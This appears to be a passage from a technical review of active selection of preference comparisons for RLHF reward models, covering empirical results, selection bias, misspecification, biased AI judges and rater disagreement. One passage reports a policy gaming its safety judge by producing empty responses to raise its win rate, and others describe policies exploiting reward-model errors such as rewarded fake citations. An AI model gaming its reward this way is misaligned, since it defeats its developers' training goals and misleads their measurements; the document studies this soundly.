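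Double Thompson sampling was among the worst rules in the 30-model experiment, but the tests measure different abilities. To pick the best of 100 responses, a reward model has to be accurate about the strongest candidates, and double Thompson sampling collects comparisons between those candidates. A benchmark like RewardBench 2 also tests whether the reward model can recognise plainly wrong or unsafe responses.

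In 2026, Asghari and colleagues updated the reward model and the policy after each batch of 64 prompts, starting from a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model and using up to 200,000 prompts. The current policy wrote 16 responses to each prompt. An ensemble of 100 heads predicted the preference between each pair of responses, and a simulator labeled the pair on which the predictions varied most. This method matched ordinary offline RLHF trained on 200,000 labels with fewer than 20,000.

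That more than tenfold saving combines two changes. In the offline version, all the compared responses came from the original policy, and the team trained the reward model and then the policy only after collecting every label. The new version selects pairs actively, but it also collects labels on responses from the improving policy, which would help even if the pairs were chosen at random. Asghari and colleagues included a baseline, "online RLHF", that makes it possible to separate the two effects. Like the new version, it updates both models after every batch and samples 16 responses, but it labels a random two of them.

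The contribution of selection is the gap between this online baseline and the full method. As a hypothetical example, if the online baseline needed 50,000 labels to reach the same win rate, online training would account for a fourfold reduction in labels and selection for a further 2.5-fold reduction. Asghari and colleagues plot the online baseline's win rate but quantify only the combined reduction. They conclude that each change brings a large gain. The comparison seems to isolate the effect of selection fairly well, since the full method's more complex reward head didn't improve the other versions when the team added it to them.

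Earlier online training methods improved for a while and then got sharply worse. Adding a small positive constant to every training signal prevented this, and both the online baseline and the full method use this constant. Without it, a comparison with random online selection could have reflected which run collapsed first more than which pairs were informative.

The paper's projected thousandfold saving with a million labels comes from fitting curves to the existing results and extending them well beyond that data. The saving also combines the effects of online training and selection. Asghari and colleagues put the gains in earlier work on active exploration at twofold to fivefold.

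### When random selection won

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, compared active and random selection in online DPO, where the policy writes fresh responses at every step. They used four policies with about 1.7 to 7 billion parameters and 10,000 examples for each of three tasks: harmlessness, helpfulness and general instruction following. AI judges, ranging from a weak, older reward model to GPT-5, provided the labels. Every run had 625 training steps, and both selection methods had the same labelling budget.

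The active rule, from Muldrew and colleagues, combines high-entropy prompts with large gaps in DPO's implicit reward. It uses uncertainty only to choose prompts and has no ensemble, although Oh and colleagues call it uncertainty-based. The experiment therefore doesn't test rules that select near-ties or rules based on ensemble disagreement.

The win rate is how often the judge preferred the trained policy's responses to those of the starting policy, so 0.5 means no improvement. Over all 27 combinations of task, policy and judge, random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 and active selection in 10. Many of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. But random selection did better in all six comparisons that used a judge from the GPT-5 family, sometimes by a wide margin. With GPT-5-mini as the judge on harmlessness, Qwen3-1.7B reached 0.851 with random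 selection and 0.664 with active selection. With GPT-5 as the judge on instruction following, a seven-billion-parameter policy reached 0.547 with random selection and 0.490 with active selection, so training with active selection did not improve on the starting policy.

Active selection did sometimes prevent large losses of general ability. Oh and colleagues tracked accuracy on seven standard benchmarks to check whether the policies were losing general abilities. When Gemma-2B trained on harmlessness with random selection, its accuracy fell by an average of 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another. With active selection, it changed by less than half a point. These averages come from only three runs each and hide large differences between runs. For random selection with the first judge, the standard deviation was 15.9, which is about what one run losing 28 points and two losing almost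 none would give.

Active selection didn't reliably prevent collapse. On harmlessness, Llama-3.2-3B also collapsed in some runs with random selection and in none with active selection, but the reverse happened on instruction following with the same judge. With another judge on that task, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-1.7B lost more than nine points on average under both methods. A few lucky or unlucky runs could explain much of this variation.

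Active selection was also slower, taking 181 seconds instead of 9 (20.2 times as long) for one cycle of choosing comparisons and updating the policy. That time includes generating candidates and training as well as choosing pairs. The delay is hard to justify when an AI judge provides labels almost for free, but it matters less with human raters. If a GPU costs $4 an hour, the extra 172 seconds cost about 19 cents, less than the price of one human label. In the 30-model experiment, the active learning loop took 32 GPU-hours, compared with 600 for generating the responses.

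Lin and colleagues also collect fresh responses in each round of DPO. They report that their rule, which favours pairs unlike those already chosen, consistently outperformed existing selection methods across several models and datasets. The failure in Oh and colleagues' experiments may therefore be due to the one rule they tested rather than to active selection for online DPO in general, and they acknowledge that other rules might do better.

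### Why the results conflict

Active selection can help only if some comparisons in the pool are more useful than others. Suppose half of the pairs give the reward model no information and the other half are equally informative. The best possible selection rule would then need half as many labels as random selection.

Responses from 30 very different models vary widely in quality, which gives a selection rule large differences to choose from. When Melikidze and colleagues reran double reverse Thompson sampling with only the 15 largest models, the average gain from DPO fell from 0.112 to 0.017, less than random selection achieved with the full pool. A pool of just the five largest and five smallest models gave 0.090, so variety mattered more than the number of models.

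Oh and colleagues suggest that random selection did well in their experiments because fresh responses from the current policy are already informative. Yet Asghari and colleagues also took all their candidates from the current policy and found a large benefit from selection. In one of their examples, the policy was asked for the sentiment of a comment and gave both "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." A rater's choice between these gives almost no information about whether an answer is right. The selection rule preferred the pair "positive" and "Neutral". When a policy often gives the same answer in different words, random selection wastes many labels. How often this happens depends on the prompts and on how randomly the responses are sampled, which may partly explain why the two studies disagree.

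**Label noise.** Google DeepMind's simulated raters made random mistakes, but with exactly the probabilities that the Bradley–Terry model assumes. The judge in the 30-model experiment scored each response once, so a given pair always had the same winner. Human raters are less predictable, and Melo and colleagues put typical agreement between them at 60% to 75%, which makes it harder to tell informative pairs from uninformative ones.

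*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tested active selection on simulated robots and mazes, mainly with artificial labels that always favoured the sequence of actions with the higher total reward. With crowd-sourced human labels, no method did better with active selection than with random selection. None of the methods predicted the human labels well either, so the active rules had poor models to work with. Noise in the human labels may explain why active selection didn't help, but it isn't the only possible cause, since active selection sometimes did worse than random selection with the artificial labels too.

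In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) tested selection rules in a simulation without a language model or human raters. They gave 100 items hidden scores and drew the outcome of each comparison from those scores, with some ties. Their best rule worked like a Swiss chess tournament, in which each round pairs items with similar results. It needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, while a Bradley–Terry model fitted to random pairs needed more than 17,500 to outperform it. Near-tie selection can thus save most of the labels when the aim is to rank a fixed list and the noise is well behaved. But the items had no text or other features, so comparing two of them gave no information about the quality of a new item, which a reward model has to predict. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos present the method as a way to assemble training data,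 not as a replacement for the reward model.

The uncertainty estimates from Gleave and Irving's ensemble barely predicted its errors, and selecting outputs by such estimates is close to picking at random. The experiments with the clearest gains from uncertainty-based selection used ensembles designed to keep their members different, such as Google DeepMind's ensemble of 100 heads. Oh and colleagues measured only the entropy of the policy's responses, which is how spread out they were. High entropy may mean that the policy is uncertain which answer is best, but it can also mean that the prompt has many good answers, as a request for a short poem does.

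The advantage of active selection over random selection depends on the labeling budget. If the pool is fixed, every rule ends up with the same comparisons once the budget covers the whole pool. Any advantage must shrink as the budget nears that point, so a saving measured halfway through can't be assumed to hold at a larger budget. A pool that the policy keeps refilling doesn't run out, so the advantage could grow with more labels, as Asghari and colleagues project. When a rule's model has been trained on only a few labels, the rule has little information to choose with.

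A better log-likelihood, a higher benchmark score and a better policy are different results, and InfoMax shows that one can improve while another gets much worse. Win rates can also mislead when the same judge supplies the labels and the final grades, because a policy that learns to exploit the judge's mistakes will score higher and higher. In one of Oh and colleagues' runs, the judge was a reward model for safety, and Gemma-2B gradually stopped answering. By step 500, all 16 sampled responses were empty, and therefore harmless, and the model's win rate had risen above 0.70.

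Asghari and colleagues also used the same simulator to label responses and grade the policy, although they graded it on new prompts. Their result shows that selection helped the policy learn the simulated preferences. It doesn't show whether people would also have liked the resulting policy more, and the tenfold reduction in labels might be much smaller with human raters.

### How many results involve people

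Almost none of the language-model results above come from people rating comparisons that a rule had chosen for them. The experiments by Gleave and Irving and by Melo and colleagues used human judgements, but both took them from the same older collection of labelled summaries. The 30-model experiment and the online DPO experiments used AI judges, and both Google DeepMind experiments used simulated raters.

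*Subspace Inference* also used crowd-sourced labels, but for control tasks. In *RLTHF* (2025), GPT-4o labelled most comparisons and people labelled a selected few. On a dataset about helpful and harmless answers, human labels on 6% of the comparisons raised the accuracy of the preference labels from 74.7% to 89.6%. On the Reddit summaries, human labels on 7% raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. These gains are relative to GPT-4o alone. Human labels on a random 6% or 7% would also have helped, so the figures don't show how much of the gain was due to selection.

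Replaying old labels also misses some effects of active selection on raters. A person who reads hundreds of near ties in a row may get tired, slow down or start guessing. Someone who only sees pairs with one excellent and one terrible response may stop reading carefully. Because the old labels came from ordinary batches, a replay can't detect either problem. To detect them, an experiment would need to assign some live raters to random comparisons and others to selected ones, then record how long they take, how often they agree and how good the final model is.

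### Use in practice

Published training recipes mostly use fixed procedures to choose which responses to pair. According to Melikidze and colleagues, the open models Zephyr, Tulu 3 and Olmo 2 all used broadly the same method. Several models answer each prompt, a judge scores or ranks the answers, and a fixed rule picks a preferred and a rejected response, regardless of how certain their quality is. Olmo 3 and SmolLM3, both from 2025, paired responses from a large and a small model in the same family, without a judge.

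These recipes choose comparisons deliberately, and the last one favors pairs likely to differ greatly in quality, but they aren't active learning because they don't update the choice as labels come in. They are also weak evidence of how companies choose comparisons for paid human raters, since scoring every response first makes sense only when scores are cheap. In 2024, Dwaracherla and colleagues described sampling both responses directly from the policy as the standard practice in RLHF.

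Meta aimed for variety in its procedure for Llama 2 without using a formal selection rule. Google DeepMind's 2026 experiment is closer to production in one respect, because its prompts came from an internal collection that the company routinely uses after pretraining. But the raters were simulated, so the experiment is evidence of serious interest in active selection, not of its use in human labelling.

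## How selection can bias the fitted reward model

In legal review, some lawyers objected that a chosen set of training documents would be unrepresentative and would therefore bias the classifier. The same objection applies to uncertainty selection for reward models. It runs together three claims:

- The selected set is unrepresentative, meaning that its mix of comparisons differs from the pool's.
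- Error measured on the selected set is biased, meaning that it differs systematically from the reward model's error on the pool.
- The fitted reward model is biased, meaning that it is wrong in a consistent direction, such as scoring long responses too high, and more labels chosen the same way don't correct it.

Suppose a pool holds 800 clear pairs, each with a reward gap of 3, and 200 near ties, each with a gap of 0.2, and that a reward model has every gap exactly right. Uncertainty selection sends raters 100 pairs, all of them near ties, although near ties make up only 20% of the pool. Raters choose the higher-scoring response in about 55% of the selected pairs, but would do so in about 87% of the whole pool. Because the selected set is unrepresentative, the accuracy measured on it is far too low as an estimate for the pool, even though the reward model has no error.

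Selection can still bias the reward model, because developers fit it by minimising its average loss on the selected set. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021) point out in *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning* that this average is a biased estimate of the loss on the pool, and that almost all active learning research uses it anyway.

### Why selection might do no harm

A selection rule can use the prompts, the responses and the labels collected so far, but not the label a rater is about to give. So if 70% of raters prefer A to B, the next rater has a 70% chance of picking A, whether the pair was chosen at random or by the rule. Statisticians use the term covariate shift when the mix of pairs changes but the probability of each answer to a given pair stays the same.

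The loss that the reward model minimises, given plenty of labels, is

L(θ) = Σ over pairs of q(pair) · ℓ(θ, pair)

Here θ is the model's parameters, q is the share of labels that each pair receives, and ℓ is the expected Bradley–Terry loss on that pair. Each ℓ is lowest when the predicted probability equals the share of raters who choose A. If one parameter setting achieves this on every pair, it minimises every term in the sum, and therefore the whole sum, for any q. Selection changes only q, so the best setting stays the same.

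Filtering comparisons after labelling is different, because the filter depends on the answer. Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer A, 15 of them only weakly, and 40 prefer B, 20 of them only weakly. Dropping the weak preferences leaves 45 votes for A and 20 for B. The share for A rises from 60% to 69%, and the fitted gap in reward doubles from about 0.4 to 0.8, which collecting more data with the same filter would not correct.

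The argument that selection is harmless has three premises. Raters' answers must depend only on the pair in front of them, which would be false if a long run of near ties made people careless. Some setting of the reward model's parameters must match the true preferences on every pair. The labelled comparisons must also be varied enough to rule out all other settings.

In *Information-based objective functions for active data selection* (1992), David MacKay derived several selection rules. They all assume that the model can represent the true pattern, and MacKay warned that this assumption "may prove to be their main weakness".

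In *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022) tested adaptive selection on simulated preferences. Each simulated person chose between a gamble and no change in their money. An adaptive rule picked the most informative of 200 gambles to offer next, and the fitted model assumed that people follow expected utility theory, the classical account of rational choice. When the simulated people did follow it, adaptive and random selection both reached nearly the best possible predictions, and adaptive selection did so sooner.

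Sloman and colleagues then simulated people who follow cumulative prospect theory, which describes real choices better than expected utility theory does. They used settings that no version of expected utility theory can imitate. Adaptive selection now led to systematically worse predictions than random selection across the 200 gambles. The selection rule and the task hadn't changed, so the harm came from combining an unrepresentative set with a model that couldn't fit the choices. The fitted model was far simpler than a reward model, so the experiment shows that the harm is possible but not how large it is likely to be in RLHF.

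### When the model can't match the preferences

A misspecified reward model can't fit every pair well, so its fit depends on which pairs are selected for rating. Suppose half the pairs in the pool differ in length by one paragraph and half by four, and raters choose the longer response 73% of the time in both groups. The reward model adds a fixed amount θ for each paragraph, so it can't predict 73% for both groups.

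Uncertainty selection picks the pair with the smallest predicted gap. The predicted gap is θ for pairs that differ by one paragraph and 4θ for pairs that differ by four, so it always picks pairs that differ by one. In this example, D-optimal design always picks pairs that differ by four, because a larger difference constrains θ more tightly. The table shows what each fit converges to with unlimited labels. The last column gives the squared error in the predicted probability, averaged over the pool.

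| Comparisons labelled | θ | Predicted win rate, one extra paragraph | Predicted win rate, four extra paragraphs | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.30 | 57% | 77% | 0.013 |
| Uncertainty selection | 1.00 | 73% | 98% | 0.031 |
| D-optimal design | 0.25 | 56% | 73% | 0.014 |
| Truth | – | 73% | 73% | – |

Uncertainty selection produces a reward model that is exactly right about the pairs raters saw but badly overrates very long responses. More labels don't correct this, because they only make the estimate of θ = 1 more precise, and a policy trained against this model is strongly rewarded for rambling. D-optimal design selects an equally lopsided set of pairs, but its reward model is almost as accurate as the one from random selection. The harm therefore depends on which pairs are missing and how the model extrapolates to them, not just on how far the selected set differs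 from the pool.

Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, make this more general. They call the truth f\*, the best prediction that the model class allows f̄, and the fitted prediction f̂. The mean squared error is then

E[(f̄ − f\*)²] + E[(f̂ − f̄)²] + 2 · E[(f̄ − f\*)(f̂ − f̄)]

The first term is the error from misspecifying the model, which no choice of data can reduce. The second is the error from missing the best fit available to the model. The third can be positive or negative. It is negative when the data pull the fit in the opposite direction to the misspecification error, so the two partly cancel.

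If we treat the fit to random pairs as the best available fit in the paragraph example, the error under uncertainty selection is 0.0129 + 0.0346 − 0.0161 = 0.0314. The last term is negative because labelling only the one-paragraph pairs corrects their prediction, which was too low in the random fit. That benefit is smaller than the damage to the four-paragraph predictions. Tang and colleagues propose a selection rule that favours this kind of cancellation as well as informative and representative data.

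They also observe that active learning uses the model both to choose the data and to learn from it. In the paragraph example, the choice was the same for any positive θ. In a larger reward model, errors about what raters value can also distort the estimate of which comparisons are informative.

Assuming that people's choices are noisier than they are can partly remedy the bias, and it reduced the bias in simulations by Sloman and colleagues. In their regression experiments, nearly all of the improvement came from the vaguer model being less wrong, and hardly any came from the change in which data were selected. Christiano and colleagues' assumption that raters answer at random 10% of the time may help in a similar way, though they adopted it for another reason. The drawback of assuming more noise is that the model learns less from each label.

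Real reward models are much more flexible than the one in the table. A large language model can easily learn that extra length stops helping. Farquhar and colleagues also found that the bias from selection can help large neural networks trained on little data. But a reward model that trains only a final layer on top of frozen features is less flexible. Any Bradley–Terry model also gives each response a single score, which can't represent every pattern of disagreement among raters.

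### Judges whose mistakes stop cancelling

An AI judge can cause a similar problem even if the reward model is flexible, because the labels then follow the judge's preferences. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, define the judge's error on a pair, δ, as its chance of preferring the first response minus the chance that a person would. With X as the difference in features between the responses, the pull on the reward model at the true human preferences is

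b = E[ δ · X ]

The average is taken over the comparisons the judge labels. If b is zero, the judge's mistakes cancel out and don't affect the fitted reward model. Selecting which comparisons to label changes the average, so it can keep the mistakes from cancelling.

Suppose one response in each pair uses bold type, which people don't care about, and X is 1 for bold type. The judge picks the bold response 10 percentage points too often in near ties and 10 points too rarely in clear pairs. If the pool has equal numbers of near ties and clear pairs, b = 0.5 × 0.1 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0. If uncertainty selection sends only near ties to the judge, b = 0.1. Where people would split 50–50, the judge splits 60–40, so the reward model learns that bold type adds about 0.4 to the reward.

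Checking the judge against people on a random sample might not reveal this, because Du and colleagues show that a judge can pass an ordinary calibration test on that sample and still bias the reward model on selected pairs. They instead estimate human preferences and the judge's deviations together, and choose comparisons that help distinguish them. On data from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots, this reduced the average loss from choosing a worse policy by 29.1%, compared with a similar design that ignored the judge's deviations when choosing comparisons. They measured that loss with a proxy rather than by training a new policy.

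### Comparisons that nobody labels

*Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning* (Dasgupta and Hsu, 2008) gives a simple example, with data in four groups along a line, where uncertainty sampling settles on the wrong answer no matter how many labels it gets.

| Group, from left to right | Share of the data | True labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | Negative |
| 2 | 5% | Positive |
| 3 | 5% | Left half negative, right half positive |
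| 4 | 45% | Positive |

The classifier is a threshold that labels everything to its right positive and everything to its left negative. The best threshold lies between groups 1 and 2 and misclassifies only the left half of group 3, an error of 2.5%.

Learning starts with labels for a few randomly chosen points. Since groups 1 and 4 hold 90% of the data, ten such points have a 35% chance of all coming from those two groups. If they do, the classifier places its threshold midway between the two groups, inside group 3. Uncertainty sampling then selects the unlabelled point nearest the threshold, which is also in group 3. Points on the left of that group are labelled negative and points on the right positive, so the threshold settles in the middle of the group, and every later point is selected from there too.

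This threshold gets all of group 2 wrong, so its error is 5%, twice the minimum. A million more labels chosen the same way would only locate the middle of group 3 more exactly. With 1,000 random labels, about 50 would come from group 2 and about 25 from the left half of group 3. The best threshold would make about 25 mistakes on those labels and this one about 50, so fitting the classifier to them would select the best threshold.

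No single threshold fits all four groups, so this classifier is misspecified. A more flexible classifier alone wouldn't fix the problem. One that could mark any stretch of the line as positive could in principle get every point right, but without a label from group 2, nothing in the training data would lead it to mark that group's stretch as positive. The premise about variety fails here because the labels rule out too few of the possible answers.

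The example also shows how much early models can matter, since ten unlucky labels determined where all the later ones went. With weekly deliveries, the early versions of a reward model select thousands of comparisons before anybody can see what those versions have missed.

Dasgupta explains in *Two faces of active learning* why some methods avoid this problem. They keep every threshold that the labels haven't yet made implausible, rather than only the best one. After ten labels from the outer groups, any threshold between those groups is still possible. These thresholds classify group 2 differently, so the method requests labels there. The drawback is that such methods request labels wherever plausible classifiers disagree at all, rather than concentrating on the most informative points.

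An ensemble of reward models is a rough version of this idea. Ten thresholds scattered between the outer groups would give different predictions for group 2, so selecting by disagreement would find the mistake. If all ten started in the middle, they would make the same mistake, and selecting by disagreement would not find it. Gleave and Irving's ensemble members, which shared a pretrained language model, were probably closer to the second case. For this kind of bias, covering the plausible reward models therefore matters more than making the ensemble's average prediction accurate.

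### Confident errors

For a reward model, group 2 corresponds to a kind of response for which the model's predictions are confident but wrong. Suppose the model scores a response full of buzzwords 4 points above a plain, accurate one. It then predicts a 98% chance that a rater will prefer the response with buzzwords, when only 20% of raters would.

If the reward model is confidently wrong about a pair of outputs, a label on that pair would probably improve the model a lot. But uncertainty selection ranks the pair near the bottom because it relies on the current model's predictions. Selecting by ensemble disagreement does the same if all the members share the error.

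Random selection would find the error if the pairs aren't too rare. If they make up 1% of the pool, 1,000 random labels would include about ten of them, and raters would contradict the model on about eight. If they make up 0.1%, a random sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none. Uncertainty selection would keep missing them until it had nearly used up the pairs the model is less certain about.

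Uncertainty selection can also correct confident errors indirectly, because every comparison updates the same parameters. Suppose the reward model adds 4 points for buzzwords and 4 points for accuracy. It then predicts a tie between an inaccurate response with buzzwords and an accurate one without them. Uncertainty selection picks this pair, raters choose the accurate response, and the reward model learns to give fewer points for buzzwords. Near ties often involve a trade-off between qualities, so they are quite good at revealing a quality that the model overvalues in all responses.

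The errors most likely to survive are narrow ones that don't appear in any pair the reward model scores almost equally. For instance, a reward model might overrate fake citations only in answers to legal questions, but by so much that a response containing them never scores close to one without them. It is unclear how common such errors are in practice. Experiments that report average accuracy on a benchmark could easily miss them.

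Optimisation makes them common in the policy's output. The policy that maximises the objective from the beginning of RLHF has the form

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

so each extra point of reward multiplies a response's relative probability by exp(1/β). Suppose a bad kind of response makes up 0.1% of the reference policy's output, and the reward model scores it 4 points above everything else. With β = 1, its share rises to about 5%. With β = 0.5, it rises to about 75%. Real training stops short of this ideal policy, but it moves in the same direction.

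### From selection to policy and back

The changed policy then writes the responses for the next pool. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes that the choice of pairs determines which distinctions a reward model can learn, and that the optimised policy can change the distribution of future comparisons. Together these make a loop:

1. The selection rule leaves out some kind of response.
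2. The reward model, with no labels on it, scores it by extrapolating from other responses, and sometimes scores it too high.
3. The policy learns to write more of it.
4. Developers build the next pool, and the rule selects from it again.

If developers keep using the original pool, the reward model may never be trained on the bad responses. Sampling fresh responses from the current policy adds them to the pool, but this doesn't always break the loop. Suppose 5% of the policy's responses are now bad, and each new comparison pairs two fresh responses to the same prompt. About 10% of the pairs then contain exactly one bad response, so 1,000 randomly selected comparisons would include about 100 such pairs. If only 20% of raters prefer the bad response, about 80 of those labels would contradict the reward model.

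Uncertainty selection would skip these pairs again because the predicted probability is still 98%. It might well pick the rare pairs in which both responses are bad, since their scores are close. Labels on those pairs show which response is less bad but give little information about how either compares with a good one.

Fresh sampling therefore breaks the loop only if the selection rule picks the new responses for rating. Random selection picks them in proportion to how often the policy produces them. A rule that favours large predicted gaps would probably pick them too. Selecting by ensemble disagreement could also work, because heavy optimisation often produces responses unlike the training data. Asghari and colleagues combined fresh responses with disagreement in their simulation and saw steady gains, so the loop isn't inevitable.

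Timing also matters, because a fault is harder to detect once most of the policy's responses have it. If 99% have it, only about 2% of fresh pairs can reveal it, because in nearly all the others both responses are faulty. Developers can avoid this by pairing each new response with one from an earlier policy. They also have to collect the labels before optimisation has gone far, and the raters have to be able to see the fault. If raters score fake citations as highly as the reward model does, more labels will only reinforce the error.

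Fresh sampling is worse at correcting the opposite mistake, where the reward model scores a good type of response too low. If the score is 4 points too low and β is 1, a type that made up 5% of the policy's output falls to about 0.1%. It then almost disappears from the next pool, so people rarely rate it and its score stays too low. This is usually less dangerous than rewarding bad responses, but it could gradually remove an unusual style or a minority viewpoint from the policy's output. Keeping some responses from earlier policies or other models in the pool would guard against this.

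Training a policy directly with DPO doesn't avoid the problem. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that DPO's loss constrains the policy only on the responses in the training data, so a policy can minimise the loss and still behave arbitrarily on all other responses. In their simplified analysis, where each response has a separate probability, a response that never appears in a comparison gets no preference signal, and a training step leaves its probability unchanged.

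Training a language model on one response can also change the probability of others. In an experiment with a single comparison, Kim and colleagues saw the probability of a similar response rise along with that of the preferred one. This effect can fill gaps in the data sensibly or spread a mistake. Kim and colleagues recommend updating both the policy and the source of its training responses over several rounds. Even this can't reach a response that the reference policy would never write, because the formula above multiplies the reward term by a probability of zero, so someone has to add such responses from outside.

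Even then, raters judge each pair exactly as they would have if it had come up at random. The loop causes harm by controlling which pairs are available for them to judge.

### Reusing selected comparisons

Developers usually keep preference data longer than the model used to select it, and they may replace the underlying language model within months. They may also use a small model to select comparisons for a larger one, because retraining the larger model in every round would take too much computation.

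van Tulder and Loog (2022), in *On the reusability of samples in active learning*, call the model that chooses the data the selector and the model that later trains on them the consumer. They count a selected set as reusable only if the consumer does better with it, on average, than with a random set of labels. This is a sensible test, since a project that fails it would have been better off without active learning.

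They argue that no selection rule can pass it for every consumer. A rule that selects more of some kinds of item must select fewer of others, and a consumer that depends on the neglected kinds will learn more from a random sample. Their experiments with several classifiers and datasets support this, since some pairs of selector and consumer worked well and others did worse than random selection.

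It is hard to predict which pairs of classifiers can share data. A 2011 study by Tomanek and Morik, which van Tulder and Loog describe as the most extensive, reached no clear conclusion. The results did not support even the natural guess that similar classifiers can share data. That study and two others with similar results tested only uncertainty sampling, which strongly biases the selected set and does nothing to limit that bias, so other selection rules may produce more reusable data.

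All of these tests used classifiers. The closest evidence for preferences comes from the 30-model experiment by Melikidze and colleagues, in which an ensemble chose comparisons for training other models. On one set of prompts, the comparisons InfoMax chose worked well for training reward models but not policies, while large-gap comparisons worked well for both. Moving from reward models to policies changes the purpose as well as the model, but a developer who keeps comparison data for years will probably want to use it for both.

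A better reward model may not correct its predecessor's mistaken assumption if it inherits comparisons selected using that assumption, because the selection can leave out the evidence against it. In the paragraph example, suppose the next model can represent the fact that extra length stops helping after one paragraph. If it inherits the comparisons chosen by uncertainty selection, all its training pairs differ by one paragraph, and a fixed bonus for every paragraph still fits the labels perfectly. With random comparisons, half of its data would show that four extra paragraphs win no more often than one.

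## What selection does when raters disagree

A reward model gives each response to a prompt one score, whoever is asking. When raters want different things, there may be no set of scores that predicts their choices on every pair, however large the model. The fitted scores are then a compromise that depends on the mix of comparisons.

Suppose a prompt has three responses, a, b and c, and every rater has a fixed ranking and always answers accordingly:

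| Ranking, best to worst | Share of raters |
|---|---|
| a, b, c | 45% |
| b, c, a | 40% |
| a, c, b | 10% |
| b, a, c | 5% |

Adding up the groups, 55% of raters prefer a to b, 60% prefer a to c, and 90% prefer b to c.

No Bradley–Terry model can match all three figures, because its reward gap between a and c has to equal the gap between a and b plus the gap between b and c. A 55% preference corresponds to a gap of 0.20 and a 90% preference to a gap of 2.20. The gap between a and c would then be 2.40, so 92% of raters should prefer a to c, but only 60% do. Assuming that raters make random mistakes doesn't solve the problem. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that a single Bradley–Terry model can't in general represent a mixture of people who each follow their own Bradley–Terry model.

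### Ranking by average win rate

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, showed that when raters compare every pair equally often, the fit to such data ranks responses by Borda count. This voting rule here scores each response by its average win rate against the others.

The proof is short. For each response y, the loss is lowest when

Σ over opponents z of [ σ( r(y) − r(z) ) − P(y preferred to z) ] = 0

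The model's predicted average win rate for y therefore equals y's actual average win rate. A response with a higher reward also has a higher predicted average, so ranking responses by reward gives the same order as ranking them by average win rate. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) gives the same equations with a small extra term that keeps the rewards from growing without limit.

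In the example, the average win rates are 57.5% for a, 67.5% for b and 25% for c, so b comes first even though most raters prefer a to b. Of all raters, 40% rank a last and only 10% rank b last. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe this as favouring breadth of acceptability, which can give bland responses an advantage over distinctive ones.

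Now suppose the selection rule skips b–c because the answer is so predictable. The table compares the two fits, each with unlimited labels.

| Pairs labelled | Reward of a | Reward of b | Reward of c | a beats b | a beats c | b beats c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three equally | 0.96 | 1.25 | 0 | 43% | 72% | 78% |
| Only a–b and a–c | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0 | 55% | 60% | 55% |
| Raters' actual choices | – | – | – | 55% | 60% | 90% |

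With b–c missing, a comes first. No label was wrong in either case. The second fit looks better on its training data because it matches both labelled pairs exactly. Its prediction for b–c is 35 points too low, but only labels on that pair would show this.

Even if the rule sometimes selects b–c, a can still come first. With 100 labels each for a–b and a–c, this happens whenever b–c gets fewer than 20. Uncertainty selection can also reverse the ranking after a balanced start. In the balanced fit, a–b has the smallest predicted gap, so the rule selects more a–b comparisons. Once a–b has more than three times as many labels as each of the other pairs, a overtakes b. The gap between a and b is still the smallest, so the rule never selects the other pairs again.

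Optimisation turns this small change in scores into a large change in behaviour. If the reference policy produces all three responses equally often and β is 0.1, the optimal policy produces response b 95% of the time after the balanced fit and response a 87% of the time after the other fit.

A majority of raters prefers a to each of its rivals, while b is the better compromise. Developers could defend either choice, but here the selection rule determines which one wins, probably without anyone noticing.

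Developers might prefer the response with the highest average reward across raters. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always find it from anonymous comparisons, because a comparison doesn't record how strongly the rater feels. In their example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users come from high-income families. These users would slightly rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. The low-income students need that information badly, but their comparisons count no more than anyone else's.

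### There is no neutral mix of pairs

Random selection also favours some answers over others, because it weights each opponent by how often it appears in the pool. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, point out that a win rate always depends on which prompts and competing responses the data collector chose.

Shirali and colleagues give an example in which a small change in the mix of sampled responses changes which one ranks first. Two equally large groups of raters disagree about which of two responses is best, and a third response is acceptable to both groups. When the third response makes up 2% of the sample, one of the disputed responses ranks first, but at 4% the other does. This reversal occurs even with unlimited data.

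They found a similar reversal using a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle. They estimated a reward for each answer among Republicans, Democrats and everyone else, then calculated Borda counts. Moderately changing how often each answer served as an opponent put a different answer first. The disagreement came from real respondents, but the result was calculated from their survey answers and did not test a reward model.

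With random pairs, the fit at least follows a Borda count weighted by the pool. That result assumes the two responses are drawn independently, whereas a selection rule picks them together. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, see no obvious way to extend the Borda result to such pairs. They prove that when pairs are selected this way, the best attainable average value to users can exceed the trained policy's by an arbitrarily large factor. This is a worst-case result and provides little information about typical losses. Still, they find it concerning that Chatbot Arena, which ranks models with a Bradley–Terry fit, deliberately collects extra comparisons for new and highly ranked models.

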